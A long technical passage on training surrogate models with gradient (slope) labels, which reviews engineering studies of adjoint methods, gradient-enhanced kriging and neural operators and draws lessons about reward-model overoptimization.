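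Slope labels have a clearer advantage when the training data vary in only some directions. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks could extrapolate a linear function well if the training data covered every direction, but much less well if some inputs were fixed or always positive. Suppose the true reward is 2 × detail − length, and detail and length are equal in every training answer. The reward then equals either one, so a surrogate that gives each a weight of 0.5 fits every value perfectly. If length is easier to add than detail, the optimizer will tend to add length, and each unit raises the surrogate's score by 0.5 but lowers the true reward by 1. The true gradient at a single training answer, (2, −1), would expose the mistake. One value label on a long answer with little detail would also expose it, if the developer knew to collect one.

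### The distance that slope labels buy

The falling-reward condition makes it possible to work out how far a search can safely go. Suppose it starts at a data point where the true gradient has length g and the slope error has length e. As before, the true gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let K be the corresponding limit for the surrogate's gradient. After the search has travelled a distance s,

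- the true slope is at least g − Ls, and
- the slope error is at most e + (L + K)s, because both gradients may have changed.

True reward can't start to fall until the slope error catches up with the true slope. This cannot happen before

s = (g − e)/(2L + K).

With g = 1, L = K = 0.5 and an initial slope error of 0.4, true reward is guaranteed to rise for a distance of at least 0.40. Removing the slope error extends this guaranteed distance to 0.67. Slope labels cannot extend it further unless they also reduce K, because the remaining limit comes from curvature, which cannot be determined from the slope at a single point.

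The formula gives a conservative estimate of the safe distance. In one dimension, with these numbers and no initial slope error, true reward could not begin to fall before a distance of 2, because the true slope could not reach zero sooner. With many inputs, the safe distance is shorter because the two gradients can also come to point in different directions.

A surrogate trained only on values may have ripples as well as a slope error at the data, and ripples make K large. In the example from Yao and colleagues, K is nearly 1,000 when k = 100. A search that starts at a point near 0.9 where the slope error happens to be zero has a guaranteed distance of less than 0.002. If slope training smooths out the ripples, it could extend the guaranteed distance much more than correcting the initial slope alone would.

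Slope labels may not remove all of the initial error. In the main example of Fisher and colleagues, slope labels made the predicted slopes of very large networks only slightly more accurate. If slope labels reduced the error from 0.4 to 0.35, the guaranteed distance would grow only from 0.40 to 0.43. Slope labels also add little when training on values already produces good slopes, as it did for the surrogates inside the image classifiers of Czarnecki and colleagues.

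The extra distance helps more if the developer labels new outputs as the search proceeds. If the true slope stayed near 1, three rounds of 0.67 would move the search about as far as five rounds of 0.40. Each round would also need new slope labels, so the saving depends on how much those labels cost.

### A peak beyond the data

Suppose the true reward is x·exp(−x), which rises to 0.368 at x = 1 and then declines, and all the labels are at points between x = 0 and x = 0.5. The table compares three surrogates that fit their labels exactly. The last surrogate fits four values at evenly spaced points.

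| Surrogate | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Line through two values | 0.607 | 1.82 |
| Cubic through two values and two slopes | 0.393 | 4.04 |
| Cubic through four values | 0.396 | 4.05 |
| True reward | 0.368 | 0.149 |

Adding slopes at the two labelled points cuts the error at x = 1 from 0.24 to 0.03. Adding two more values instead cuts it by almost the same amount. At x = 3, both cubics are further from the truth than the line. None of the three surrogates has a peak, so gradient ascent on any of them passes x = 1 and keeps going while the true reward falls.

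The distance formula gives a more modest result for the same example. At x = 0.5 the true slope is 0.30 and the line's slope is too steep by 0.30, so the formula doesn't guarantee any rise in true reward for the line. The cubic with slopes has no slope error there, so the formula guarantees that true reward will rise as x increases by another 0.11, to about x = 0.61, which is still well short of the true peak.

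A simpler surrogate, the parabola through the two values and the slope at 0.5, would have worked better. It peaks at x = 0.75, where the true reward is 0.354, almost the maximum. A parabola through three evenly spaced values also peaks, at 0.69, so whether the surrogate turned downward in this example depended more on the type of curve than on the type of label. A ReLU network is more like the line. If it matched the value and slope at 0.5 exactly and continued straight from there, it would predict 1.06 at x = 3, which is closer than the line's 1.82 but still seven times the true reward.

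Slopes add accuracy near the data, which can still help if something else keeps the search there. If the developer subtracts 0.2 from the score for each unit increase in x, gradient ascent from x = 0.5 on the cubic with slopes stops at 0.65, close to 0.63, where the true reward with the same penalty is highest. On the cubic through four values it stops at 0.66. On the line it never stops, because the line's slope of 0.61 exceeds the penalty.

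The penalty works only for an optimizer that moves in small steps. Beyond x = 1.14, the cubic with slopes again rises faster than the penalty, and at x = 3 its penalized score is 3.44, compared with 0.21 at the stopping point. An optimizer that compares scores across the whole range would choose the distant input. In the ripple example, by contrast, the local search failed and the global search was safe.

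## Slope-trained surrogates in aerodynamic and structural design

Engineers can get slope labels with little extra computation because they can differentiate the known equations that their simulators solve. They usually use the adjoint method, which gives the slope of one output, such as drag or the stress at a point, with respect to every design variable for about as much computation as one more solve.

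### One extra solve for every slope

Two blocks sit in a row between two walls. Springs of stiffness k₁, k₂ and k₃ join the left wall to block 1, block 1 to block 2, and block 2 to the right wall, respectively. The forces f on the blocks and their displacements u satisfy Ku = f, where the matrix K has rows (k₁ + k₂, −k₂) and (−k₂, k₂ + k₃). If every stiffness is 1 and a force of 3 pushes block 2 to the right, then u = (1, 2).

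Suppose the designer wants to know how the force in the left spring, J = k₁u₁, depends on each stiffness. Differentiating Ku = f gives

K(∂u/∂kᵢ) = −(∂K/∂kᵢ)u.

Solving this system shows how the displacements respond to one stiffness, so the direct approach takes one solve per design variable. But the designer doesn't need every displacement. The force depends on them only through the vector g = ∂J/∂u, which is (1, 0) here, and the designer needs only

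gᵀ(∂u/∂kᵢ) = −gᵀK⁻¹(∂K/∂kᵢ)u.

The factor gᵀK⁻¹ is the same for every stiffness. The adjoint method computes it once, by solving Kᵀλ = g, where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. In the example, λ = (2/3, 1/3). Each slope then takes only some multiplication:

dJ/dkᵢ = ∂J/∂kᵢ − λᵀ(∂K/∂kᵢ)u.

The first term is the direct effect of kᵢ on J, which is 1 for k₁ and 0 for the others. The three slopes are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. They add up to zero because doubling every stiffness halves the displacements and leaves the forces unchanged.

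The adjoint method saves two solves with three springs and 999 with 1,000 springs. But each output has its own g and needs its own adjoint solve, so a designer who wants the slopes of the stress at 1,000 places has to solve 1,000 adjoint systems.

The method also works for airflow, whose equations are nonlinear. The matrix of derivatives of the flow equations, taken at the solution, replaces K, so the adjoint system is still linear. In *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Using Gradient-Enhanced Multifidelity Neural Networks*, Nagawkar, Leifsson and He timed the flow and adjoint solves for an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) with 13 design variables. The flow solve took 141 seconds on average. The adjoint solves for drag, lift and pitching moment took 102 seconds altogether and gave 39 slopes. Nudging each variable in turn and rerunning the flow solve would have taken about 30 minutes.

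### Kriging with slopes

Many engineers build their surrogates by kriging, their name for Gaussian process regression. Kriging treats the unknown function f as a random curve whose values at nearby inputs are correlated. With one input, a common choice for the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2),

where one unit of x is roughly the distance over which the function changes appreciably. A slope is the limit of a difference between two values, so its covariances follow from differentiating k. The covariance between f(x) and the slope f′(x′), for example, is (x − x′)k(x, x′). Gradient-enhanced kriging puts the value and slope labels into a single list, fills a matrix with the covariance of every pair, and uses it to compute the most likely curve given the whole list.

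If the only label is a value v at x = 0, kriging predicts v·exp(−x²/2). Adding a slope s at the same point changes the prediction to (v + sx)·exp(−x²/2), which follows the tangent line near the label and returns to the average far from it. Kriging also gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is 1 everywhere before any data are added. The slope lowers the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.16 at x = 0.5, but at x = 3 it is almost exactly 1 with or without the slope. The standard deviation therefore grows as the search leaves the data, a warning that a plain ReLU network does not provide.

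Adding full gradients makes the matrix much larger, because it has one row per label. With n points and d variables, the number of rows rises from n to n(d + 1). For 100 points in 50 variables, that is 5,100 rows instead of 100. The work of solving the system grows with the cube of the number of rows, so it becomes about 130,000 times as large. According to Lin and colleagues, this has kept people from using full gradients even in problems with a few variables.

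One remedy is to keep only part of each gradient. Using a single directional slope per point doubles the number of rows and multiplies the computation by 8. Another remedy is to turn the gradient into a few extra value labels, using the approximation f(x + hv) ≈ f(x) + h∇f(x) · v for small steps h in the directions v that matter most. Engineers can find those directions with partial least squares, which identifies the combinations of variables most closely related to the output. Adding three labels per point multiplies the computation by 64. Both remedies discard some of the gradient information, and neither fixes ordinary kriging's difficulty with large datasets.

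Slopes also make the matrix harder to invert accurately. The condition number measures how much solving a system can magnify small errors in the labels. For two points 0.1 apart, with the covariance above, it is about 400 for values alone and nearly 100 million for values and slopes together. Over that distance, the two slopes almost determine the rise between the points, so the labels are nearly redundant, and a tiny inconsistency among them can change the curve a lot. Engineers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, which treats every label as slightly noisy. This stabilizes the fit but loses some of the slopes' precision.

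Neural networks avoid the large matrix. When Lin and colleagues trained a network on a function of 30 variables, adding gradients to the loss barely changed the training time.

### Networks on test functions and airfoils

Berguin (2024), in *Jacobian-Enhanced Neural Networks*, fitted smooth networks to both values and slopes with a Sobolev loss. On two test functions with three and four training points, a network trained on values alone missed the trend, while the slope-trained network reproduced the curve almost perfectly.

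The optimization test was less flattering. Berguin used the Rosenbrock function of two variables,

y = (1 − x₁)² + 100(x₂ − x₁²)²,

which has a long curved valley with its lowest point at (1, 1). Both networks trained on 181 points, and gradient searches on both stopped short of the minimum. Each surrogate had slight undulations along the valley floor that trapped the search, although they were weaker in the slope-trained network.

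The reason is that slopes vary widely across the search area. The gradient's length reaches about 5,000 at the corners but is only 1 at (0.5, 0.25) on the valley floor. A slope error of about 1 is negligible in the training loss, but it is enough to cancel the true slope in the valley. Berguin fixed this by "polishing" the network, which means continuing to train it with up to about 1,000 times more weight on small slopes. The search then reached the minimum almost exactly.

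Polishing depends on having training points near the optimum. Here, 81 of the points formed a regular 9 × 9 grid from −2 to 2 in each variable, which included the optimum, (1, 1), so picking the best training point would have found it. The experiment is good evidence about why slope-trained surrogates still have false minima, but weaker evidence that polishing would find a minimum that was not among the training points.

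Bouhlel, He and Martins (2019), in *mSANN model benchmarks*, published the data and scripts for a more realistic test, a study of airfoils at subsonic and transonic speeds. SMT's *learning airfoil parameters*, a page in the documentation of the open-source Surrogate Modeling Toolbox, describes a subsonic dataset of this kind with 16 inputs: seven for the airfoil's curvature, seven for its thickness, and one each for the speed of the flow and the angle at which it meets the wing. A flow solver supplied the slopes. Berguin, reviewing the study, reports that slopes improved accuracy and reduced the training data needed, provided that they did not take too much computation to obtain.

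Bouhlel and colleagues also ran their shape optimizations with both the slope-trained network and the simulator. Comparing the results is the right way to check whether the network's optimum is real, but it can't show how much the slopes contributed to the quality of that optimum. Measuring their contribution would take a third optimization, using a network trained on values alone.

Nagawkar and colleagues compared networks by the amount of simulation each needed to reach a target accuracy, counting a gradient as one extra evaluation. On a smooth formula with 20 variables, the target was to explain 99% of the variation at new points. The slope-trained network reached it with 2,500 values and 2,500 gradients, while the value-only network still fell short with 10,000 values. Training on slopes therefore cut the number of evaluations needed by more than half. If anything, this count overstates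 the computation gradients require, since three gradients took less time than one flow solve in the airfoil timings.

Adding an approximation of the function that takes little compute further reduced the data needed, to 300 values and 300 gradients of the true function, along with 30,000 samples of the approximation. In the airfoil problem, where the approximation was the same flow computed on a coarser mesh, the corresponding reduction was only 2%. At transonic speed, with a shock wave over the airfoil, optimization reduced the airfoil's drag by 77.2 counts, or 43.8%. (A drag count is 0.0001 of the drag coefficient.)

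These results come from a handful of problems, and aerodynamic results transfer poorly to others. In *ShapeBench*, Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) ran eight optimizers on tasks from eight families of aircraft and car shapes. The average correlation between the optimizers' rankings on different tasks was 0.013, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, so knowing the best method for one shape barely helps predict the best method for another.

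### Structures and materials

In structural design, some slopes require no extra solve. Engineers often minimize compliance, the force times the displacement it causes, to make a structure as stiff as possible for its weight. In the spring example, the compliance is fᵀu = 6. Because g is then the force vector f and K is symmetric, the adjoint solution λ equals the displacement u, which the engineer already has. The slopes are −1, −1 and −4, so stiffening the right-hand spring reduces compliance four times as much as stiffening either of the others by the same small amount.

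The same shortcut works in topology optimization, where an algorithm sets how much material goes in each of thousands of small cells. One solve gives the compliance and thousands of slopes, so slope labels for a surrogate take little extra computation. But this also makes a surrogate less necessary, since an engineer who needs a single design can follow the simulator's own gradient. A surrogate is worth training when many designs, loads or starting points share the same training data.

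Stress is harder because engineers care about its maximum, and the slope of a maximum jumps when a different part of the structure becomes the most heavily loaded. Engineers often replace the maximum with a smooth approximation such as (Σσᵢᵖ)^(1/p). For the three springs, whose forces have magnitudes 1, 1 and 2, this formula gives 2.002 with p = 8. A single adjoint solve then gives the slopes of the approximation. A larger p follows the true maximum more closely, but the slope changes more abruptly and is informative over a shorter distance.

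Slopes play a different role in material models. An elastic material stores energy W when stretched by a strain ε. The stress is the slope dW/dε, and the stiffness is the second derivative. Suppose the true energy is ε²/2 for strains up to 1, in convenient units, and a network's prediction is off by 0.001·sin(100ε). The energy error never exceeds 0.001, but the stress error can reach 0.1, a tenth of the largest true stress, and the stiffness error can reach 10, when the true stiffness is 1. A simulator that uses this network may compute a negative stiffness and fail to converge, even if nobody is optimizing anything.

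Sobolev training suits this problem especially well because a stretching test directly measures stress, which is the slope of the energy. Researchers have extended the approach to elasto-plastic materials, such as metals that bend permanently once the stress passes a limit. In many models of these materials, the slope of the function that defines the limit also sets the direction in which the material flows. A model with an accurate limit but inaccurate slopes would predict the right load for yielding but the wrong deformation afterward.

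### Where slopes gain little, and where values are enough

A slope label describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a design, and shocks can make that neighbourhood unrepresentative of designs further away. A textbook rule for the drag caused by shock waves is 20(M − M₀)⁴ when the Mach number M is above a critical value M₀, and zero below it. Every slope below M₀ is therefore zero, however many are collected. The extra drag is about 1 count at 0.05 above M₀ and 20 counts at 0.1 above it. Slopes can still help at transonic speeds, as in the study by Nagawkar and colleagues, if the training designs include shocks.

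The adjoint method differentiates whatever the simulator computes, including its numerical errors. A coarse mesh can leave the values nearly right but the slopes much less accurate, as happened in Bressan and colleagues' simulation of a layered porous material.

Berguin measured how much slope error a network could tolerate. On a test function with many ripples, slopes estimated from nearby values helped until their average error reached about 7%. Beyond that, training with them was worse than ignoring them, and giving them a weight between 0 and 1 did not fix this. That result is compatible with Dai's rule, which lowers the weight of noisy slopes, because the rule is meant for random errors. Berguin's errors came from estimating slopes over steps too long for the function's curvature, and such errors do not average out.

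Other engineers have succeeded with values alone. In *Deep Neural Operators Can Serve as Accurate Surrogates for Shape Optimization* (2023), Shukla, Oommen and colleagues used 40 simulated airfoils to train a neural operator, a network that predicts the whole flow around a shape. They used it to maximize the lift-to-drag ratio and confirmed the results in a flow solver. But their airfoils varied in only two variables, and the flow was slow enough to avoid shocks. Covering 13 variables as densely as 40 points cover two would take about 26 billion simulations.

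*Enhanced data efficiency using deep neural networks and Gaussian processes* (2020) weakens the case that slopes are necessary. It optimized a transonic airfoil with eight shape variables using a network trained only on values. This led to nearly the same optimum as following adjoint gradients, with far fewer simulations. The best version combined the network with a Gaussian process and kept running the simulator at promising designs during the search, which gave a better result than searching on the network alone with the same amount of computation.

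### Guarding against a false optimum

The simplest protection is to re-run the simulator at the surrogate's preferred design, and results from Fazliani and colleagues show why this is needed. One of their surrogates, NeuralFoil, predicts an airfoil's drag with an average error of 0.37% in easy conditions and 2.0% in difficult ones. When they maximized the ratio of lift to drag, the surrogate's results differed from the solver's by about 9% at the best design and by up to 18% at others along the way. Taking a ratio magnifies errors, and the optimizers had also moved to the edge of the range where NeuralFoil is reliable. On another task, minimizing drag over several flight conditions, the gap never exceeded 2.67%.

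Fazliani and colleagues optimized passenger car designs using a surrogate trained on simulations that someone else had run under a restricted licence, and they had no simulator to check it with. Every optimizer they tried produced a car with very low predicted drag and a visibly drooping rear. The benchmark's diagnostic tool, which combines automated checks with a language model's review of the designs, flagged the cars as likely products of the surrogate's errors. It suggested requiring a minimum ground clearance at the rear, which blocks this particular mistake but leaves the surrogate unchanged.

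A more systematic protection is the trust region, a limit on how far each step may go. In the late 1990s Natalia Alexandrov and colleagues adapted trust regions to surrogates of any kind. At the current design x₀, the engineer runs the simulator and its adjoint, then corrects the surrogate m so that its value and slope there are exactly right:

m₀(x) = m(x) + [f(x₀) − m(x₀)] + [∇f(x₀) − ∇m(x₀)] · (x − x₀).

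This property is called first-order consistency. The optimizer finds the best design according to m₀ within a given radius of x₀, and the engineer runs the simulator on that design. If the real improvement is close to the predicted one, the engineer accepts the design and may enlarge the radius. If the real improvement is much smaller, the engineer stays at x₀ and shrinks the radius.

The earlier example of a reward x·exp(−x), which peaks at x = 1, shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the surrogate is a straight line, corrected at x = 0.5 to have the right value and slope, both 0.303, and the engineer accepts steps that achieve at least a quarter of the predicted gain. With a radius of 1, the line leads to x = 1.5 and a predicted gain of 0.303. The simulated gain is 0.031, about a tenth of that, so the engineer rejects the step and halves the radius. The next proposal is x = 1, where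 the predicted gain is 0.152 and the real gain is 0.065, so the engineer accepts it. The true slope at x = 1 is zero, so the search stops at the real peak.

Shrinking the radius works because the surrogate's slope is correct at the centre, so a short enough step is sure to improve the design unless it is already at a stationary point. If the engineer corrected only the value and the surrogate's slope had the wrong sign, every step would make the design worse, however short. Accurate slopes at older designs, however many, do not guarantee an improvement at the current one.

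Engineers without an adjoint solver can still simulate each proposed design, add the result to the training data and refit the surrogate. The simulation keeps them from accepting a bad design, and refitting corrects the surrogate where the optimizer exploited it. But each false optimum requires another simulation, and simulating a car took about 90 processor-hours. They also lose the guarantee that the search will eventually make progress.

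### The loop or the slopes?

Lin and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they ran the same loop with and without slope training. Their test problems required finding the best trade-offs between two or three conflicting objectives. In the 50-variable version, each method started with 500 evaluated designs and then chose 20 batches of 25 more, refitting its surrogate after every batch. The 8-variable version started with 60 designs and added 20 batches of five. They ran each method 25 times on each of 27 problems. The table compares the slope-trained network with two alternatives in the same loop, showing on how many problems it did significantly better, about the same, or significantly worse.

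| Alternative to the slope-trained network | 8 variables: better / same / worse | 50 variables: better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, values only | 22 / 4 / 1 | 18 / 8 / 1 |
| Gaussian process, values only | 8 / 6 / 13 | 24 / 1 / 2 |

Training on slopes helped on most problems and almost never hurt. The exceptions were mainly functions with many ripples, as in the 2017 experiments of Czarnecki and colleagues. But with eight variables, a Gaussian process without slopes did significantly better than the slope-trained network on 13 problems and significantly worse on only 8. With 50 variables, the Gaussian process did worse than the network, partly because Lin and colleagues could fit it to only 300 points at a time.

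The value-only network also did well against methods with no surrogate. On one 50-variable problem, an evolutionary search ended at an average distance of 1.91 from the best trade-offs, the value-only network at 1.18 and the slope-trained network at 0.65. Using a surrogate therefore reduced the distance somewhat more than adding slopes to its training did. The slope-trained network also beat a method that followed the true gradients directly, without a surrogate, on 19 of the 20 problems where both could run, so the slopes were much more useful for training a surrogate than for guiding the search directly.

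Lin and colleagues gave every method the same number of evaluations and did not count the gradients toward that number. If a gradient took as long as an evaluation, the slope-trained network's data would have taken twice as long to compute as its rival's. Some of its advantage would probably disappear if both had the same computing time, though the 20-variable result of Nagawkar and colleagues suggests that not all of it would.

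When a loop checks each proposed step by simulation, training on slopes mainly reduces the number of simulations needed. In Bian and Xie's experiment, the optimizer rejected useless steps whether or not the network had trained on slopes. The network trained without slopes wasted more evaluations, but it could not lead the search to a worse design. Without this loop, a slope error can mislead the search with nothing to correct it, as happened when Berguin's searches stopped in false minima.

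None of these studies varied both slope training and re-running the simulator on the same problem with the same amount of computation, so they don't show how much slope training would achieve on its own. Slope training alone is the most relevant case for a reward model that stays fixed while a policy trains against it. For reward models, the counterpart of re-running the simulator is asking people to judge the policy's latest answers. When Wolf and colleagues did the equivalent with repeated rounds of labelling, overoptimization shrank without any slope labels.

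## Neural surrogates for physical systems, with and without slope training

The cleanest test of slope training is to train the same network twice, once on values alone and once on values and slopes, then run the same optimizer on each with no simulator to correct it. Evaluating both results with the true function shows how much the slopes contributed. Several groups have run this test on neural operators.

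A neural operator is a network whose input and output are whole functions instead of a few numbers. The input might be how easily heat passes through each point of a metal plate, and the output the temperature at each point. A computer stores each function as values at grid points, often thousands of them, so many neural operators compress the functions first. One kind describes the input as a weighted sum of, say, 100 typical patterns and the output as a weighted sum of 300, and trains an ordinary network to predict the output weights from the input weights. A Fourier neural operator instead breaks functions into waves and learns how to rescale and mix the low-frequency ones. An engineer can compute the quantity to minimize, such as peak temperature, from the predicted temperatures, so one trained network can serve many objectives.

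### Controlling sources and flows

*Efficient PDE-Constrained Optimization Under High-Dimensional Uncertainty Using Derivative-Informed Neural Operators* (Luo, O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues, 2023) sets up a problem in which 49 sources in a 7 × 7 grid feed a substance that diffuses through a square of material. The optimizer chooses source strengths between −4 and 4 to produce a target pattern. Because the material's permeability varies randomly from place to place, the optimizer minimizes the average mismatch over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

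Luo and colleagues trained neural operators on 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 simulations, each with a random material and random source strengths from the permitted range. An optimizer then followed each network's slopes to a solution, averaging over 2,048 materials at every step. They estimated each solution's true objective value from 8,192 materials and repeated the whole procedure ten times. For comparison, they ran the optimizer on the simulator itself, with 16 to 256 materials per step.

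For both target patterns tested, the slope-trained networks found better solutions than direct simulation did, with less than a tenth as many simulations. Networks trained on values alone beat direct simulation for only one pattern, a sine wave. The networks' advantage came from averaging over more materials, not from being more accurate than the simulator they learned from. Direct simulation with a few dozen materials finds a solution that suits those particular materials, and its results varied a lot from run to run. A network is fast enough to average over thousands of materials, which replaces this random error with the network's own bias, and slope training kept that bias small.

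Training on slopes also changed which size of network worked best. Without slopes, the larger of two networks overfitted and predicted less accurately than the smaller one. With slopes, the larger network was more accurate and kept improving as the data grew, while the smaller one stopped improving. This may be because slopes gave the larger network far more labels than parameters. It has about 340,000 parameters, and 512 simulations provide only about 150,000 output numbers to fit. Slopes add 49 labels for each of those numbers, or more than 7 million in total. That puts the network in the range where Fisher and colleagues found that slopes help. A reward model with billions of parameters would still have more parameters than labels if each human judgment of a slope yielded only one number.

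The source problem suits slope labels unusually well. The pattern is linear in the source strengths except for one small term, which near the two targets is at most a few percent of the main one. For a given material, the value and the 49 slopes at a single setting therefore almost determine the result at every other setting.

The second problem, fluid flowing past a blunt body, is much less linear. Eighteen variables control how fast fluid enters or leaves through the body's sides, and the speed of the oncoming flow is random. When the goal was to reduce drag, slope-trained networks roughly matched direct simulation while using about a tenth as many simulations, but value-only networks were not worth building for a single optimization. When the goal was to make the flow behind the body match a target, slope-trained networks had a tenth of the error of direct simulation while using a hundredth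 as many simulations. Value-only networks also did well on this goal, needing about a tenth as many simulations as the direct method.

In the flow problem, a network trained with slopes on 256 simulations made larger average errors on new inputs than a network trained on the values from 2,048 simulations. Yet the optimizer found better solutions with the slope-trained network, for both goals. This bears directly on overoptimization because anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on held-out values would have picked the network that led to worse solutions.

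That comparison still favours slopes when the time to compute them is included. Each control variable takes one linear solve, but all the solves use the same matrix, which is factored only once. In the source problem, the first solve took 0.37 seconds, including the factoring, and each later one took 0.004 seconds. All 49 slopes of the entire pattern thus took about 0.56 seconds, compared with 0.87 seconds for the simulation. In the flow problem, computing slopes added only about a quarter to the time needed to generate the data, so the data for the 256-simulation network took less than a sixth as long to produce as the data for the value-only network in that comparison.

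Luo and colleagues also built a three-dimensional version in which one simulation took 30 minutes on 48 processor cores. Using a slope-trained network built from 448 simulations, they found a solution in 53 seconds. Finding a reference solution with the simulator would have taken far too long, so this example shows that the method scales but not how close the solution was to the optimum.

Gong and colleagues extended the comparison to shape design. They treated every shape as a stretched version of one reference shape, so the network could work on a fixed grid and slopes with respect to shape became ordinary derivatives. On three problems, including flows in two and three dimensions, slope-trained networks gave more reliable optima than value-only ones. The slope-trained networks needed 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than optimizing on the simulator, even for a single optimization and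 with the training simulations counted.

### Recovering a hidden field

Yao and colleagues tested Fourier neural operators on inverse problems, where the goal is to find the input that best explains a few noisy measurements of the output. The three equations they used describe a substance that diffuses and reacts, waves passing through a varying material (the Helmholtz equation), and a swirling fluid (the Navier-Stokes equations). The optimizer minimized the mismatch between the predicted output and the measurements, plus a penalty on inputs unlike the training data. They then compared the recovered input with the one they would have recovered using the real simulator.

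On a 65 × 65 grid, a full slope label contains the slope of each of 4,225 outputs with respect to each of 4,225 inputs, or about 18 million numbers per simulation. Yao and colleagues tried two ways to shrink it. One keeps only the slopes between the 289 most important input patterns and the 289 most important output patterns. The other compares slopes on a coarser grid. The table gives the error in the recovered input for the diffusion-reaction problem.

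| Training simulations | Values only | Values and compressed slopes | Values and coarse-grid slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 42.8% | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| 1,024 | 26.3% | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| 2,048 | 15.5% | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| 4,096 | 14.4% | 13.0% | 14.1% |

Training on slopes cut the error by almost two-thirds with 512 simulations but made hardly any difference with 2,048. On this problem, adding slopes therefore helped about as much as quadrupling the data. Yao and colleagues report a larger reduction in data for predicting new outputs and slopes, where slope training needed less than a tenth as much.

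In the fluid problem, the value-only networks predicted the flow better as the training set grew, but their slopes improved much less than those of the slope-trained networks, and the inputs recovered with the value-only networks hardly got closer to the reference. In the wave problem, a value-only network trained on 4,096 simulations predicted outputs about as well as a slope-trained network trained on 512, but its slopes were slightly less accurate and the input recovered with it was much further from the reference. These results agree with the bounds that Yao and colleagues proved, which include slope error as well as value error. But they recovered only one input per equation, so small differences between the methods, such as those in the lower half of the table, may not mean much.

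Training on slopes as well as values is much slower. On the diffusion-reaction problem, one training step took 0.014 seconds with values alone, 0.44 seconds with coarse-grid slopes and 1.67 seconds of total processor time with compressed slopes. A hundredfold increase is tolerable when each simulation takes many minutes, because generating the data then takes most of the time. It would be a serious obstacle for a large reward model, where training is already a major part of the computation.

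### Slopes from the governing equation

Computing slope labels in advance also takes time and disk space, and engineers have to recompute them if they change the inputs or the grid. *Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency* (Yang, Lu and Mou, 2026) avoids this step by checking the network's slopes against the governing equation during training.

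A one-variable example shows how. Suppose the simulator solves u³ + u = a for u. When a = 2, the solution is u = 1. Differentiating the equation with respect to a gives

(3u² + 1)w = 1,

where w is the slope of u. At u = 1 this becomes 4w = 1, so the true slope is 0.25. If the network's slope is 0.5, the left-hand side is 2 instead of 1. Training reduces the square of this gap, which pulls the slope toward 0.25 even though nobody has computed the right answer. With one variable, computing it would only take a division. With thousands, it would take the solution of a large linear system, whereas measuring the gap still takes only multiplication. Yang and colleagues measure the gap in four random input directions per training example at each step.

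The gap can be a poor measure of slope error. If some slope errors affect it 100 times more strongly than others, squaring the gap raises that ratio to 10,000, and training barely corrects the errors with the weaker effect. Yang and colleagues therefore rescale the gap to suit each type of equation. For wave problems, they also run five steps of an iterative solver to get an approximate target slope. Running 25 steps barely improved the results, so the target slopes did not have to be very precise.

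They compared this method with value-only training and with training on stored slope labels, using five equations and three training-set sizes for each. The table shows the results for the largest training sets. Each cell gives the average value error on new inputs, followed by the average slope error.

| Equation | Values only | Slopes checked against the equation | Stored slope labels |
|---|---|---|---|
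| Diffusion-reaction | 2.98% / 10.9% | 1.65% / 6.1% | 1.07% / 3.8% |
| Helmholtz (waves) | 2.09% / 12.2% | 1.51% / 9.2% | 1.83% / 10.7% |
| Allen-Cahn (separating phases) | 0.27% / 10.8% | 0.25% / 1.7% | 0.27% / 1.5% |
| Navier-Stokes (steady flow) | 0.26% / 0.50% | 0.20% / 0.28% | 0.17% / 0.25% |
| Burgers (one-dimensional flow) | 0.58% / 182% | 0.52% / 74% | 0.57% / 178% |

The new method had a lower value error than value-only training in all 15 comparisons, and in 14 of them its error was less than 1.5 times that of stored labels. In the Allen-Cahn row, the three networks predict values almost equally well, but the slopes of the value-only network are six to seven times less accurate, so testing only values can miss large differences in slope accuracy.

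The Burgers row is more extreme. The value-only network's values were accurate to 0.6%, but its slope error was above 100%, worse than if it had predicted a slope of zero everywhere. The choice of test directions probably explains much of this. The training inputs were sums of 16 smooth bumps in time, while the test directions were random noise across the time grid, so the test directions lay mostly outside the range of ways the training inputs varied. Values give a network no information about slopes in directions where the inputs never vary, just as they could not separate detail from length when the two always rose together. Stored slope labels reduced the error to 68% with only 32 simulations but did not help with 512, and there is no obvious explanation for this.

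Checking slopes during training saves the work of generating labels and the space needed to store them. Generating labels took up to 13 hours of processor time for one equation but only 10 minutes for another, and storing them took about 5 gigabytes for the diffusion-reaction problem. Training took about as long as with stored labels on most of the equations, and twice as long on Navier-Stokes. Yang and colleagues measured the networks' accuracy but did not optimize against them, so whether the method leads to equally good optima is still untested.

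In a separate experiment on the diffusion-reaction problem, checking one random direction per step cut the value error from 9.2% to 4.7%, and checking 32 directions brought no further gain. A person might manage to judge one direction per answer for a reward model, but the result may not carry over, because training here picked a new direction each time it used an example, and it used each example 2,000 times. The inputs varied in at most 800 independent directions, so the network had ample opportunity to learn about all of them.

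### What the results depend on

These experiments are strong evidence that slope training can help an optimizer find better solutions, even when the simulator isn't used during optimization. But they share several conditions that do not hold by default for a reward model.

The surrogates' training inputs came from the region that the optimizer would search. In the source problem, Luo and colleagues drew the strengths from the same range that the optimizer was allowed to use, and in the inverse problems a penalty pulled the search back toward typical inputs. The optimizer therefore could not move far outside the region that the training data covered, even though there wasn't necessarily a training input near every optimum. Two random settings of the 49 sources are typically about 23 units apart, although each strength has a range of only 8. A reward model usually lacks this coverage, because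 optimization moves the policy away from the labelled answers. Yao and colleagues did test some departure from the training data by trying to recover a material in the wave problem that was deliberately unlike the training examples. Slopes still helped, but the penalty limited how far the search could move from typical inputs.

The slopes were plentiful and exact up to the simulator's numerical error. Yang and colleagues' method needs no labels, but it needs a known equation that a computer can differentiate, so they exclude black-box simulators. That requirement also rules out human judgment, for which nobody has an equation.

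The true functions were also smooth: a small change in a source strength changes the pattern only slightly. In text, by contrast, inserting the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

The networks of Luo and Yao and their colleagues only had to learn the physics, because an exact formula computed the objective from the predicted pattern or flow. A reward model has to learn the judgment itself, which people disagree about. As in studies with a gold model, the labels could not be consistently wrong, because the simulator that produced them also evaluated the final results.

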